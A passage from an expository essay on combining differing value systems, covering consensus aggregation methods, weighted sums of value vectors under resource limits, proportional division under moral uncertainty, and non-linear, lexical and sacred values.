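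They advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with *p* before choosing its value. In the Dutch data, the consensus was about equally far from its two extremes when *p* was near 3, and in the European data when *p* was between 2 and 3. The same *p* can therefore produce a consensus that leans towards the majority in one study and towards the outliers in another.

### What "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" mean here

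For *p* = 1, the method finds the consensus that minimises the total distance to people's answers. Both papers call this consensus utilitarian and say that it maximises total welfare. This follows only if each person's welfare falls in direct proportion to the gap between the consensus and their own answer, and neither study measured welfare.

Suppose three people score a dam at −0.2, −0.2 and 1. The consensus for *p* = 1 is the median, −0.2, which is a score against the dam. A utilitarian who accepts these scores as measures of welfare would add them, get 0.6, and build it. The consensus for *p* = 2 is the mean, 0.2, which is also a score for building, so *p* = 2 is closer to utilitarianism in the usual sense than *p* = 1 is.

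The name "egalitarian" for *p* = ∞ is doubtful too. It refers to John Rawls's concern for the worst-off, but a person whose opinion is far from the consensus may be rich and contented. The method is also based on the largest gap in any single entry rather than on who disagrees most overall. For a Dutch resident who marked three of the 30 pairs of values and options as relevant, the gaps add up to 3 for *p* = 1 and 15 for *p* = ∞, so the supposedly fairer consensus is much further from her views.

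### From shared values to shared actions

Abia Alonso (2025), in a master's thesis, objects that the method combines the tables and the preferences separately, although a person's preference for a value means little unless we know what they think that value involves. His example is security. Some people think carrying a gun promotes security, and others think it reduces it.

When people fill in the table differently, even *p* = 2 does not reproduce the weighted sum of their scores. Suppose Ann gives security a weight of 0.9 and thinks carrying a gun promotes it by 1, while Ben gives security a weight of 0.1 and judges the effect at −1. If no other value is at stake, Ann scores carrying a gun at 0.9 and Ben at −0.1, an average of 0.4. But their average weight is 0.5 and their average judgement is 0, so carrying a gun scores 0 under their consensus value system.

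When people disagree about what a value means, Abia Alonso proposes splitting it in two, for instance into private and collective security, until everyone agrees on what each one means. People then differ only in their weights. He compares two ways of combining these weights. *Value-oriented* aggregation finds the weights closest to people's own weights. *Action-oriented* aggregation finds the weights whose scores for the actions are closest to people's own scores. He proves that the two methods give the same result when *p* is 2, or when there are only two people or two values.

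In other cases the value-oriented and action-oriented methods can recommend opposite actions. Suppose three people each care about a different value and nothing else, and a wind farm affects these values by 1, −0.9 and −0.4. For *p* = ∞, the value-oriented method gives each value a weight of one third, so the wind farm scores −0.1 and is rejected. The action-oriented method aims for the midpoint of the most extreme scores, which is 0.05, so it recommends the wind farm.

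Abia Alonso also compared the methods on randomly generated value systems. For *p* = 1, the methods produced the same ranking of values in 80% of cases with three people and three values, in 20% with five of each, and in none with ten of each. Some of these differences may be harmless, because when there are few actions and many values, each action can score the same under several sets of weights.

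Looking at actions is an improvement, because the parties have to live with the decision, not the weights. Still, they may reject a consensus that is close to everyone's scores. Two of the three people in the example oppose the wind farm that the action-oriented method approves, and the sum of their scores is −0.3.

### Several agreements instead of one

*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) proposes that decisions based on a consensus should differ as little as possible from those based on each member's own values. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) tries to follow this principle by letting people form several groups. Each person has a limit on how far an agreement may be from their own value system, and people within one another's limits are linked. Each person's value system then moves repeatedly towards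 the average of those they are linked to, while also being pulled back towards its starting point. Links break when two people are too far apart, and each remaining group settles on one value system.

A person's rating has more influence on the compromise when they care more about the value being rated. In one example, four friends rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and weight the importance of safety at 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four had to agree on one rating, it would be about 3.1. This is below the plain average of 3.5, mainly because the friend with the weight of 0.6 gave a rating of 3.

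Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 participants in the Dutch consultation. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Limits equal to the median distance between participants produced eight groups, and the loosest limits produced one. Among the eight groups, one ranked becoming a major energy supplier first and another ranked it last. In the European data, the median limit produced two groups, one mainly western and less religious, the other mainly eastern but including Italy and Portugal.

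Participants were generally closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. This result is partly built into the method, because dividing people into like-minded groups shortens the distances within each group. The researchers also used the distances between value systems to set limits on how far residents would concede. They did not ask the residents, so they assumed without testing that people would accept the agreements. They suggest that separate agreements might allow different energy policies in different parts of a municipality, but such agreements do not help when everyone must share one dam.

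### Learning value systems from choices

Weights can also be learned from people's choices between pairs of options, which avoids the need for someone to turn survey answers into weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) represents each value system as positive weights that add up to 1, partly to keep the results easy to interpret. As with Tomasik's vectors, these weights depend on the units, as *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also notes.

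*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to sequences of decisions. Simulated agents compare two courses of action at a time, judging which is better by each value and which is better overall. From these judgments, the algorithm learns a shared meaning for each value, sorts the agents into groups, and finds one set of weights and one plan of action for each group.

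The algorithm was tested on 15 simulated firefighters, who valued professionalism and saving lives no matter what, and 28 simulated car users, who valued reaching their destination, safety and comfort. In comparisons held back for testing, the learned value systems matched about 97% of the firefighters' overall preferences and about 91% of the car users'. An earlier algorithm matched 92% and 89%. A good match did not guarantee the best plan, since on average only 47% of the firefighter groups' plans lay exactly on the Pareto frontier, though the others were usually close.

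The simulated agents had linear value systems by design, so the high accuracy does not show that linear weights would fit real people equally well. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave non-linear and situation-dependent value systems to future work.

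## Choosing an action when resources are limited

A weighted sum of value vectors ranks changes in the world, but the parties can choose only among changes that their resources allow. Tomasik's simplest example of adding vectors shows how much this limit matters. A paperclip maximiser, which values only paperclips, has twice as much power as a staple maximiser, which values only staples. The weighted sum of their vectors is 2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1). Tomasik takes this to mean that two thirds of all resources go to paperclips and one third to staples.

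That split doesn't maximise the sum, though it is plausible. Let x be the amount of paperclips and y the amount of staples, in units chosen so that all the resources together make one unit of either. The parties can then have any combination with x + y = 1. Tomasik's split scores 2 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 5/3, while a world with only paperclips scores 2. Moving resources from staples to paperclips loses one point per unit and gains two, so the total rises until no staples are left.

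### Three ways to read the sum

If the parties treat (2, 1) as a direction, they start from nothing and increase paperclips and staples in the ratio 2 to 1 until the resources run out at (2/3, 1/3), which is Tomasik's split. If they treat the sum as a goal instead, they look for the combination with the highest total that the resources allow. They could also treat the weights as shares, giving two thirds of the resources to the paperclip maximiser and one third to the staple maximiser, and letting each use its share as it likes.

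The table shows the amounts of paperclips and staples that result from each reading under three different limits on resources.

| Feasible combinations | Direction | Goal | Shares of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y = 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| x² + y² = 1 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.82, 0.58) |
| 3x + y = 1 | (0.29, 0.14) | (0, 1) | (0.22, 0.33) |

In the second row the frontier is a quarter circle. This happens if a share *r* of the resources makes √*r* units, so that each further bit of resources makes less than the one before. The weighted total is highest where the circle's edge is perpendicular to the vector (2, 1). That point lies in the same direction as the vector, so the products are in a 2:1 ratio. But making 0.89 units of paperclips takes 0.89² = 0.8 of the resources, so the resources are split 4:1.

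In the third row, a paperclip takes three times the resources of a staple. All the resources together make either a third of a unit of paperclips, which scores 2/3, or a whole unit of staples, which scores 1. Making only staples therefore gives the highest total, although the paperclip maximiser has twice the power.

*Value pluralism, trade-offs and efficiencies* (Hoberg and Baumgärtner, 2014) separates the question of which combinations of values are feasible from the question of which are desirable. A summed vector helps only with the second question. The paper points out that the shape of the feasible set largely determines how hard a choice is, since nobody has to weigh two values that always rise together. But even when any gain in one value requires a loss in another, two values can rise together if a third falls. Clearing a forest for its ore may produce more paperclips and more staples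 but leave less forest for a party that values it.

### Corner solutions

An optimum that gives everything to one use is called a *corner solution*. When the total is linear and the limit on resources is a straight line, there is always a corner solution, and nothing else is optimal unless the uses tie. With equal weights, for example, every split of x + y = 1 scores 1, so the total gives no reason to prefer an even split. But a faction with 50.1% of the power would get everything, leaving nothing for a faction with 49.9%.

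The weaker faction has little reason to agree to maximise the sum. If the two maximisers don't mind risk, the staple maximiser values a one-third chance of winning everything as much as a guaranteed third. Tomasik's split therefore gives each side the same expected value as a fight, if fighting uses up no resources. Maximising the sum leaves the staple maximiser worse off than a fight would.

Maximising the sum works better with several kinds of resources. Tomasik imagines that paperclip maximisers need planets for their iron and carbon, while a rival faction that wants to simulate flourishing minds needs stars for their energy. Suppose the two sides are equally powerful and there are ten planets and ten stars. Each planet is worth 2 to the paperclip side and 1 to its rival, and each star is worth 1 to the paperclip side and 2 to its rival. If they divide both kinds of resource equally, each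 side gets 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15. If the paperclip side takes all the planets and its rival takes all the stars, each gets 20.

The weighted sum selects the second arrangement because its total is 40 rather than 30. Each kind of resource goes entirely to one side, but both sides gain. They no longer both gain if one side has more than twice the other's weight. For example, if the paperclip side has three times its rival's weight, giving it a star adds 3 to the total, while giving its rival the star adds only 2, so the paperclip side gets the stars too. Dividing resources in proportion to power always gives the weaker side something, but the two sides then have to trade to reach the better arrangement. They might also trade over designs, for instance if one side could make staples that hold paperclips.

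### Splitting a fortune between moral theories

The same question arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a case called Torn Up, in which Jane is giving away her fortune. According to one moral theory, she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and according to another, she should support local soup kitchens.

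Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the first theory, which counts a dollar for deworming as five times as good as a dollar for soup kitchens. She has 40% credence in the second, which reverses the ratio. If she gives *d* per cent of her fortune to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the value of her donations is

- by the first theory: 5*d* + (100 − *d*) = 100 + 4*d*
- by the second theory: *d* + 5(100 − *d*) = 500 − 4*d*
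- in expectation: 0.6(100 + 4*d*) + 0.4(500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*.

The expected value is highest when *d* is 100, so Jane should give everything to deworming. That scores 340, compared with 308 for a 60–40 split. If her credence in the first theory fell from 51% to 49%, she would have to move her entire fortune to soup kitchens.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should split the money 60–40. Under their rule, Proportionality, someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. They argue that the rule is close to common sense and that large donors already act on something like it, citing Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that divides its money among several "worldviews".

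Kaczmarek and colleagues also question the main argument for maximising expected value across moral theories, which is that we should treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but two moral theories may have no common unit. They also find it more natural to look for a good compromise between moral theories than for a good bet on them. Proportional division avoids the problem of units, because multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten doesn't change its share. For the same reason, a theory with 1% credence controls 1% of the money, however high the stakes are under that theory.

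Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers the objection that splitting is only a habit. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into stocks. That looks like a mistake, since the number of funds of each type is no evidence of their quality. Lloyd replies that his intuition in favour of splitting under moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any such intuition he has about ordinary uncertainty.

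This reply will not persuade someone who lacks the intuition. Proportional division is easier to defend between factions, because their members can claim a fair share of common resources, whereas a moral theory has no claim on Jane's money. If she cares only about doing as much good as possible, it is hard to see why she should accept 308 when she could have 340.

### What proportional division costs

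Italy already divides some public money roughly in this way. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organisation of their choice. More than 10 million people took part in 2017, and the organisations received over 300 million euros.

Each taxpayer can name only one organisation, although many would be happy to support several. Suppose one person directs €100 to a theatre and another directs €100 to a choir, but both would be just as glad to fund the library. Each sees €100 go to something they approve of, but would see €200 if both named the library. Proportional division can therefore miss a Pareto improvement.

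The government could ask taxpayers to list the organisations they approve of, work out how much money goes to each taxpayer's approved organisations, and maximise the sum of those amounts. But Brandl and colleagues point out that all the money would normally go to the most popular organisation. People who didn't approve of it would have no reason to take part, since one more vote would rarely change the winner. They recommend maximising the product of people's utilities instead.

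*Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much total utility proportional division can lose. Suppose 100 people share a budget. Ten want all of it to go to a park, and each of the other 90 wants all of it to go to a project nobody else supports. A person's utility is the fraction of the budget that goes where they want it. Under proportional division, the park gets 10% and every other project gets 1%, for a total utility of 10 × 0.10 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. If everything goes to the park, the total is 10, but 90 people get nothing.

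This loss is close to the worst possible. Cembrano and colleagues prove that when each person wants only one project and there are *m* projects, the highest possible total is at most (√*m* + 1)/2 times the total under proportional division. That limit is about 5.3 for the 91 projects in the example, and only 1.21 for two projects. Tomasik's two maximisers come close to the two-project limit, with a ratio of 1.2 (2 divided by 5/3). Two factions that split their resources in proportion to their power therefore lose at most about a sixth of the maximum total in this model, which seems a modest sacrifice for ensuring that each gets something. The loss grows when there are many small factions.

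### When the parties cannot split the resources

Proportional division gives no answer when the options are indivisible. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' Trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path, which would kill him. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% credence in one that forbids it. She must either push him or not, so she cannot divide the choice in proportion to her credences. Even if she could save one stranger by dangling George's legs over the track, this would violate his rights completely, so it would not partly satisfy the theory that forbids pushing him.

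A weighted sum gives an answer only if the theories share a common scale. The bystander should then push George if the difference in value between pushing and not pushing is more than nine times as large on the first theory as on the second.

In other cases, dividing the resources is possible but disastrous. In Mining Safari, 10 giraffes are trapped in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B, and both shafts are about to flood. A decision-maker can use bricks to block one shaft, which saves the animals in it but drowns the others. If neither shaft is blocked, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. If half the bricks are used on each shaft, debris washes into both and every animal dies. The decision-maker is torn equally between Peter Singer's view that all these animals have the same moral status and Shelly Kagan's view that some have a higher status than others. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose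 that on Kagan's view, saving a canary is a quarter as good as saving a giraffe.

| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we apply Proportionality literally to the bricks, half go to each shaft, which is the worst possible action on both views. Blocking neither shaft has the highest average if we score it 18 and 9, as the number of survivors given by Kaczmarek and colleagues implies. They list the scores as 16 and 8, which would reduce the average to 12 and make blocking shaft B the winner. Small changes in the scores can therefore change the result of the weighted sum, but they don't affect the case against dividing the bricks.

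One way to extend Proportionality to indivisible choices is to hold a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it. In Mining Safari, an even lottery between blocking A and blocking B has an expected value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Both views rate blocking neither shaft above the lottery, so if the theories were people, they would agree in advance to block neither. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this idea into a market in which moral theories trade.

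No such deal is available in Trolley, so the lottery would leave a 10% chance of pushing George to his death. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They suggest that the bystander could instead take the action the lottery is most likely to select, which here is leaving George alone. This avoids the gamble, but a theory with 51% credence then determines the whole outcome, much as happened with the weighted sum and Jane's fortune.

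### Compromises that no weights select

Indivisible options also cause problems for the weighted sum. Suppose a town can afford either one hospital, in the north or the south, or two small clinics. The hospital is worth 1 to the district that gets it and 0 to the other, and the clinics are worth 0.4 to each district. The options' values to the north and south are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4).

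This choice has the same form as the earlier one among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), so no weights select the clinics. If better clinics are worth 0.7 to each district, they win whenever the north has between 30% and 70% of the total weight. Two equally good clinics can win only if each is worth at least half as much as a hospital, however strongly residents feel that both districts should get something.

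*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for choosing among several objectives, calls a Pareto-optimal option *unsupported* if no weighted sum selects it. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) gives a test for finding such options. No positive weights will select an option if some average of other Pareto-optimal options is better for everyone. Here the average of the two hospitals is (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4), so no positive weights will select the (0.4, 0.4) option, even if the town cannot carry out the average.

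The general result is well known in engineering, where designers often try many weights to map their options. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain geometrically why trying many weights reaches every part of the Pareto frontier only if the frontier has no dents. A theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) implies that there are no dents if the parties can mix any two actions and their utilities are linear. Factions with value vectors and a fully divisible budget therefore face corner solutions and ties, but they can reach every compromise on the frontier. Some compromises become unreachable when a project is indivisible or needs a minimum amount of money to be worth doing.

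Das and Dennis also show that even where weights can reach every point, evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced results. Tomasik's illustrative frontier for the animal welfarists and deep ecologists, which has no dents, is an example. The table shows which point on it has the highest weighted sum as the welfarists' share of the total weight rises.

| Welfarists' weight | Welfarists' utility | Ecologists' utility |
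|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 99.7 |
| 0.3 | 21.4 | 95.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 |

Raising the welfarists' weight from 0.1 to 0.3 gives them about 16 more points. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 gives them 50 more and leaves the ecologists with nothing, although the ecologists still have 30% of the weight. The weight determines the slope of the frontier at the chosen point rather than each group's share of the benefits. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, a 2024 text, warns that linear sums tend to select extreme solutions and are therefore risky when the frontier's shape is unknown.

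Other rules can choose the compromises that a weighted sum misses. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, recommend one of these, Tchebycheff scalarisation, for training software with several objectives. For each option, we measure how far each party falls short of its own best possible result and multiply that shortfall by the party's weight. We then choose the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If each district has a weight of 1, the largest shortfall is 1 for either hospital and 0.6 for the clinics worth 0.4 to each district, so we choose the clinics.

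For the paperclip and staple maximisers, with weights of 2 and 1 and the budget x + y = 1, this rule selects exactly Tomasik's split. The shortfalls are 1/3 and 2/3, and both become 2/3 after weighting. They match because there are only two factions. If three factions with weights of 2, 1 and 1 divide one budget, the rule gives them shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, whereas proportional division would give them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The rule also needs a way to break ties, because it does not distinguish clinics worth (0.4, 0.4) from clinics worth (0.4, 0.9). The largest shortfall is 0.6 in both cases.

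### What lotteries change

If the town can toss a coin to decide where the hospital goes, the clinics are no longer on the Pareto frontier, as happened to (4, 4) in the earlier example. Qiu and colleagues prove a more general result for software that makes a sequence of decisions. If the software may choose at random, its possible results form a shape with flat sides and no dents, so weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. Weighted sums can miss some of these policies if random choice isn't allowed.

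The lotteries can be simple. According to a theorem in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a party that cares about *K* objectives never needs to mix more than *K* fixed policies, provided its overall score improves whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same. For two districts, a lottery between two options is enough. The choice of those options matters, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* also shows. If the town could build the better clinics, worth 0.7 to each district, a coin toss between the hospitals would be worse for both.

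But flat sides bring back the problem of ties. All the lotteries between the two hospitals lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With equal weights they all score 0.5, and so does building the hospital in the north. With any other weights, the district with more weight gets the hospital for certain. A weighted sum therefore never gives the fair coin a higher score than both hospitals, even though the coin ruled out the clinics.

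The districts may also dislike the gamble, or the loser may refuse to accept the result. If the decision comes up regularly, as with the site of an annual festival, the districts can take turns and get the same average result without a lottery. A town that builds only one hospital cannot do this. If its residents also rule out a coin toss, the clinics are a real compromise, but no choice of weights would select them.

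### What the parties must specify besides the vector

Before the parties can act on a summed vector, they have to describe the feasible set, including what each use of their resources costs, which projects they can carry out in part, and whether they are willing to use lotteries or take turns. A change in any of these can change the best action even if everyone's values and weights stay the same, as when the price of paperclips tripled.

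The parties also have to decide whether the sum is a goal or a rule for dividing resources. If it is a goal, they need a common scale, and each party must be willing to get nothing when its resources would add more to the total elsewhere. An impartial planner might accept that, but a faction with an army probably won't. If it is a rule for dividing resources, they don't need a common scale, but they need something they can divide and a separate rule for choices like Trolley. They must also specify whether the weights apply to resources or to output. On the round frontier, giving the paperclip maximiser two thirds of the resources produces only about 1.4 times as many paperclips as staples, so "two to one" in a treaty could mean either that split of resources or twice as many paperclips as staples.

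## When values are not linear in outcomes

A summed vector is useful only if a vector can represent each faction's values. Tomasik cautions that this fails for values that are not a linear sum of their components, and his opening example includes such values. He describes the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists as having *diminishing returns*. Each side would satisfy its most important concerns first, so the last bit of control is worth less to it than the first.

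### Diminishing returns

Suppose the paperclip maximiser still has a weight of 2, the staple maximiser a weight of 1, and their resources still allow any amounts with x + y = 1. With linear utilities, the weighted sum is highest when everything goes to paperclips. Now let each side's utility be the square root of the amount it gets, so that the total is 2√x + √y. Extra paperclips raise the total at a rate of 1/√x, and extra staples raise it at a rate of 1/(2√y). If one rate is higher, moving resources to that side raises the total, so the rates are equal at the best split. This happens when x = 4y, which gives paperclips 80% of the resources.

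With logarithmic utilities, the two rates are 2/x and 1/y, and the best split is 2 to 1. More generally, if the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/x^ρ, the best split is 2^(1/ρ) to 1. A larger ρ means returns diminish faster.

| Utility of an amount x | ρ | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| √x | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| ln x | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| −1/x | 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

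The power ratio is 2 to 1 in every row, so the weights alone do not determine the split. Tomasik's division into two thirds and one third maximises a weighted sum if both sides have logarithmic utilities. But he also assumes that each side is indifferent between a guaranteed share and the same percentage chance of winning everything, whereas a side with logarithmic utility would prefer the guaranteed share.

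The factions' curves may also differ. Suppose two factions have equal weight, and one has utility x and the other √y, where x and y are their shares of the resources. The best split gives three quarters of the resources to the first. A faction can therefore lose resources by admitting that its returns diminish, and others cannot easily check such an admission. Forethought expects people to keep disagreeing about details such as the exact form of diminishing returns, even after long reflection.

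### Value systems that are easy to satisfy

Some value systems need only a small share of the resources. Tomasik mentions egoists who want one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten for backup, and people who mainly want the human race to survive. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical society in which most people have common-sense ethical views and a smaller group, the total utilitarians, wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the total utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies. Each group then has a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

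This arrangement maximizes the weighted sum under a wide range of weights. By Tomasik's figures, the Milky Way has roughly a thousandth of the stars in the Virgo Supercluster. Suppose the Supercluster is all the groups have to divide, and each group's utility runs from 0 to 1. Giving up the Milky Way lowers the utilitarians' utility by about 0.001 and raises the majority's by about 1, so the weighted sum rises unless the utilitarians have about a thousand times the majority's weight or more.

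This result depends on how the value systems are put on a common scale. If the best utilitarian future counts a million times as much as the best common-sense one, the Milky Way is worth 1,000 to the utilitarians and 1 to the majority, and with equal weights the majority gets nothing. Forethought notes this difficulty in comparing value systems that have an upper limit with those that do not.

Forethought expects much less from trade between factions whose utilities are linear in resources. Each faction wants all the resources used in its own best way, and these ways rarely coincide. Hybrid goods, as Forethought calls them, are an exception. If one faction values bliss and the other values wisdom, a society of people who are blissful and wise might give each side more than it would get from half the resources. Similar values do not make such goods more likely. If two people both value worship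 but follow different gods, they cannot worship both gods at once, and either of them may gain more from trading with an environmentalist.

A faction can also stop being easy to satisfy as it gets richer. Forethought describes people whose utility is f(x) + y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on altruistic aims. Only x has diminishing returns. If f(x) is 20√x, an extra unit of x is worth more than an extra unit of y until x reaches 100, so a person with 100 units spends them all on herself. With 10,000 units, she spends 99% on y, and her utility is linear in any further resources. A deal that satisfies her with few resources while she is poor may therefore be impossible once she is rich.

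We don't know how many people are like this. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth earns, which weakly suggests that greater wealth will not make most spending altruistic. But selfish aims, such as owning as many galaxies as possible, can also be linear.

A faction that is easy to satisfy can still be threatened. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does. Forethought calculates that if 1% of all resources went into carrying out such threats, the value of the future would fall by only 2 percentage points on a view that weighs goods and bads equally. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the future would be worse than nothing (99 − 100 = −1). Some views also place separate limits on the total value of goods and the total badness of bads. If the two limits are equal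 and a huge civilisation reaches both, its net value is zero, and additional goods cannot make up for the bads.

### Goods that need each other

A dot product also assumes that the value of one good does not depend on the amount of another. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* gave a counterexample involving food and water. With f units of food and w units of water, up to 1,000 of each, a person survives for

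0.001f + 0.001w + min(f, w) days,

where min(f, w) is the smaller of the two amounts. She can have either 1,000 units of one good or 100 units of each. With 1,000 units of food and no water she lives for one day, and with 100 of each she lives for just over 100 days.

In a weighted sum with equal weights of 0.5, the 1,000 units of food score 500 and the mixed supply scores 100, so she takes the food and dies. Other weights don't solve the problem. If the weights add up to 1, she takes 1,000 units of any good with a weight above 0.1 over the mixed supply. At least one good must have such a weight, so there is always an offer she would accept and die from.

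Other commenters replied that food and water are the wrong dimensions, since she values survival. Replacing them with the single dimension "days survived" gives the right answer. However, a faction that describes its values this way no longer shows its trading partners whether it needs food or water.

The value of a whole society may have a similar structure. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* suggests treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has an average of 0.82 but a product of only 0.1. A future that scores 0.8 on all five has an average of 0.8 and a product of 0.33. A weighted sum with equal weights would rank the first future higher, even though its product is lower.

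Philosophers use the term *organic unity* for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Examples include Ruth Chang's life with too much pleasure and *Pride and Prejudice* with an added murder-mystery epilogue, which might have more literary merit in one respect and still be a worse novel. As before, Hedden and Muñoz would count balance or unity as a further dimension if it matters in itself. If it does not, they see no reason to call the pleasant life worse, since it is better in one way and worse in none. They add that a person can favour balance by having diminishing returns on every dimension. If each dimension contributes its square root, then for a life with 100 units of pleasure and 50 of meaning, 50 more units of meaning add about 2.9, while 50 more units of pleasure add only about 2.2. Extra pleasure adds less the more of it a life already has, but it never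 makes the life worse.

They treat cases of "too much" in a similar way. Courage improves a person up to a point and then becomes recklessness, so they use closeness to the ideal amount as the dimension, not willingness to take risks. This works for one person's values but can cause trouble between factions. Suppose two factions share a building, and one thinks 18 degrees is ideal and the other 24. Representing their values now takes two dimensions, closeness to 18 and closeness to 24, instead of just temperature. Their value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles and so suggest no conflict. But between 18 and 24 degrees every gain for one faction is a loss for the other, so the conflict is now in the feasible set instead of the vectors.

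### Thresholds and lexical priority

Some values change abruptly at a *threshold*. Suppose a faction wants a species to survive, which requires at least 500 animals. If 450 are already safe, saving 40 more achieves nothing the faction wants and saving 60 more achieves all of it, so no fixed weight per animal fits both cases.

Fixed weights also fail when no amount of one thing can outweigh another. Knutsson (2016) calls this *lexicality*, which can be strong or weak. In strong lexicality, even the smallest amount of one bad is worse than any amount of another. In weak lexicality, some amount of the first is worse than any amount of the second, though a smaller amount may not be. Philosophers have held such views about goods too. W. D. Ross, for example, thought virtue better than any amount of pleasure. Knutsson finds it plausible that some torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort.

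Ordinary numbers can represent weak lexicality if the total badness of the lesser harm has a limit. For example, let each case of torture count as −60 and let *n* headaches count as −100*n*/(*n* + 1000). More than 1,500 headaches are worse than one case of torture. Two cases of torture count as −120, which no number of headaches can match because the headache total never reaches −100. But once a million people have headaches, one more counts for about a millionth as much as the first did, even though it hurts just as much.

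Strong lexicality needs a list of numbers that we compare in order. Knutsson writes two cases of torture and four of discomfort as (−2, −4), and one of torture and five of discomfort as (−1, −5). The first list is worse because −2 is lower than −1, and the second entries would matter only if the first entries were equal. Such lists can be added entry by entry, giving (−3, −9) for the two situations together. These lists look like Tomasik's vectors, but their entries aren't weighted and summed into one score.

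Gustaf Arrhenius argues against both forms of lexicality among goods, using a long series of goods in which neighbours differ only slightly in value. Knutsson restates the argument for harms, with a series that runs from torture down to mild discomfort. If some amount of torture is worse than any amount of discomfort, then somewhere in the series some amount of one harm must be worse than any amount of the next. Arrhenius finds such a jump between close neighbours implausible, but Wlodek Rabinowicz is not worried by it. Mozaffar Qizilbash suggests that the line between serious and minor harms is vague, so the jump need not occur between any two neighbours. Even if Arrhenius is right, a compromise has to deal with lexical values because some factions will hold them.

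### Sacred values

Psychologists use the term *sacred value* for something similar. *Omission and Compromise*, a paper on political groups in Italy, defines it as a moral value that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which rules out comparisons and trade-offs. Sacred values can also be secular, as with national flags.

Tomasik, referring readers to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, reports that offering people money to give up a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to concede one sacred value for another. Suppose a village might give up part of a sacred grove if its neighbours gave up part of their shrine, but would be outraged by an offer of cash, even though it prefers more money to less in its other decisions. A fixed value vector then has a positive weight on money, so adding cash to an offer can only raise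 its score. Lexical priority does not explain the outrage either, because a village that merely ranked the grove above money would refuse the cash without becoming less willing to deal. The villagers object to the kind of exchange as well as its outcome.

Some brain imaging evidence suggests that people think about sacred values differently from other values. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019), supporters of the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba decided how far they would go for various values, including fighting and dying. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control, was less active when the values were sacred, which the researchers considered consistent with less weighing of costs and benefits. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, warns that studies like this one recruited people for their extreme views, which limits how far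 the findings apply to anyone else. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) concludes that business-like negotiation would probably fail in conflicts over sacred values and that material incentives could backfire, though it accepts that calculation also plays a large part in struggles for power. A faction may also refuse to trade as a bargaining tactic, and its value vector cannot distinguish this from a sacred value.

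### Using a vector for small changes

A vector can still be a good approximation when the changes are small. Suppose a faction's utility is √(hk), where h is the amount of happiness and k the amount of knowledge. The weight on each dimension is the rate at which utility rises as that dimension increases:

- weight on happiness: ½√(k/h)
- weight on knowledge: ½√(h/k).

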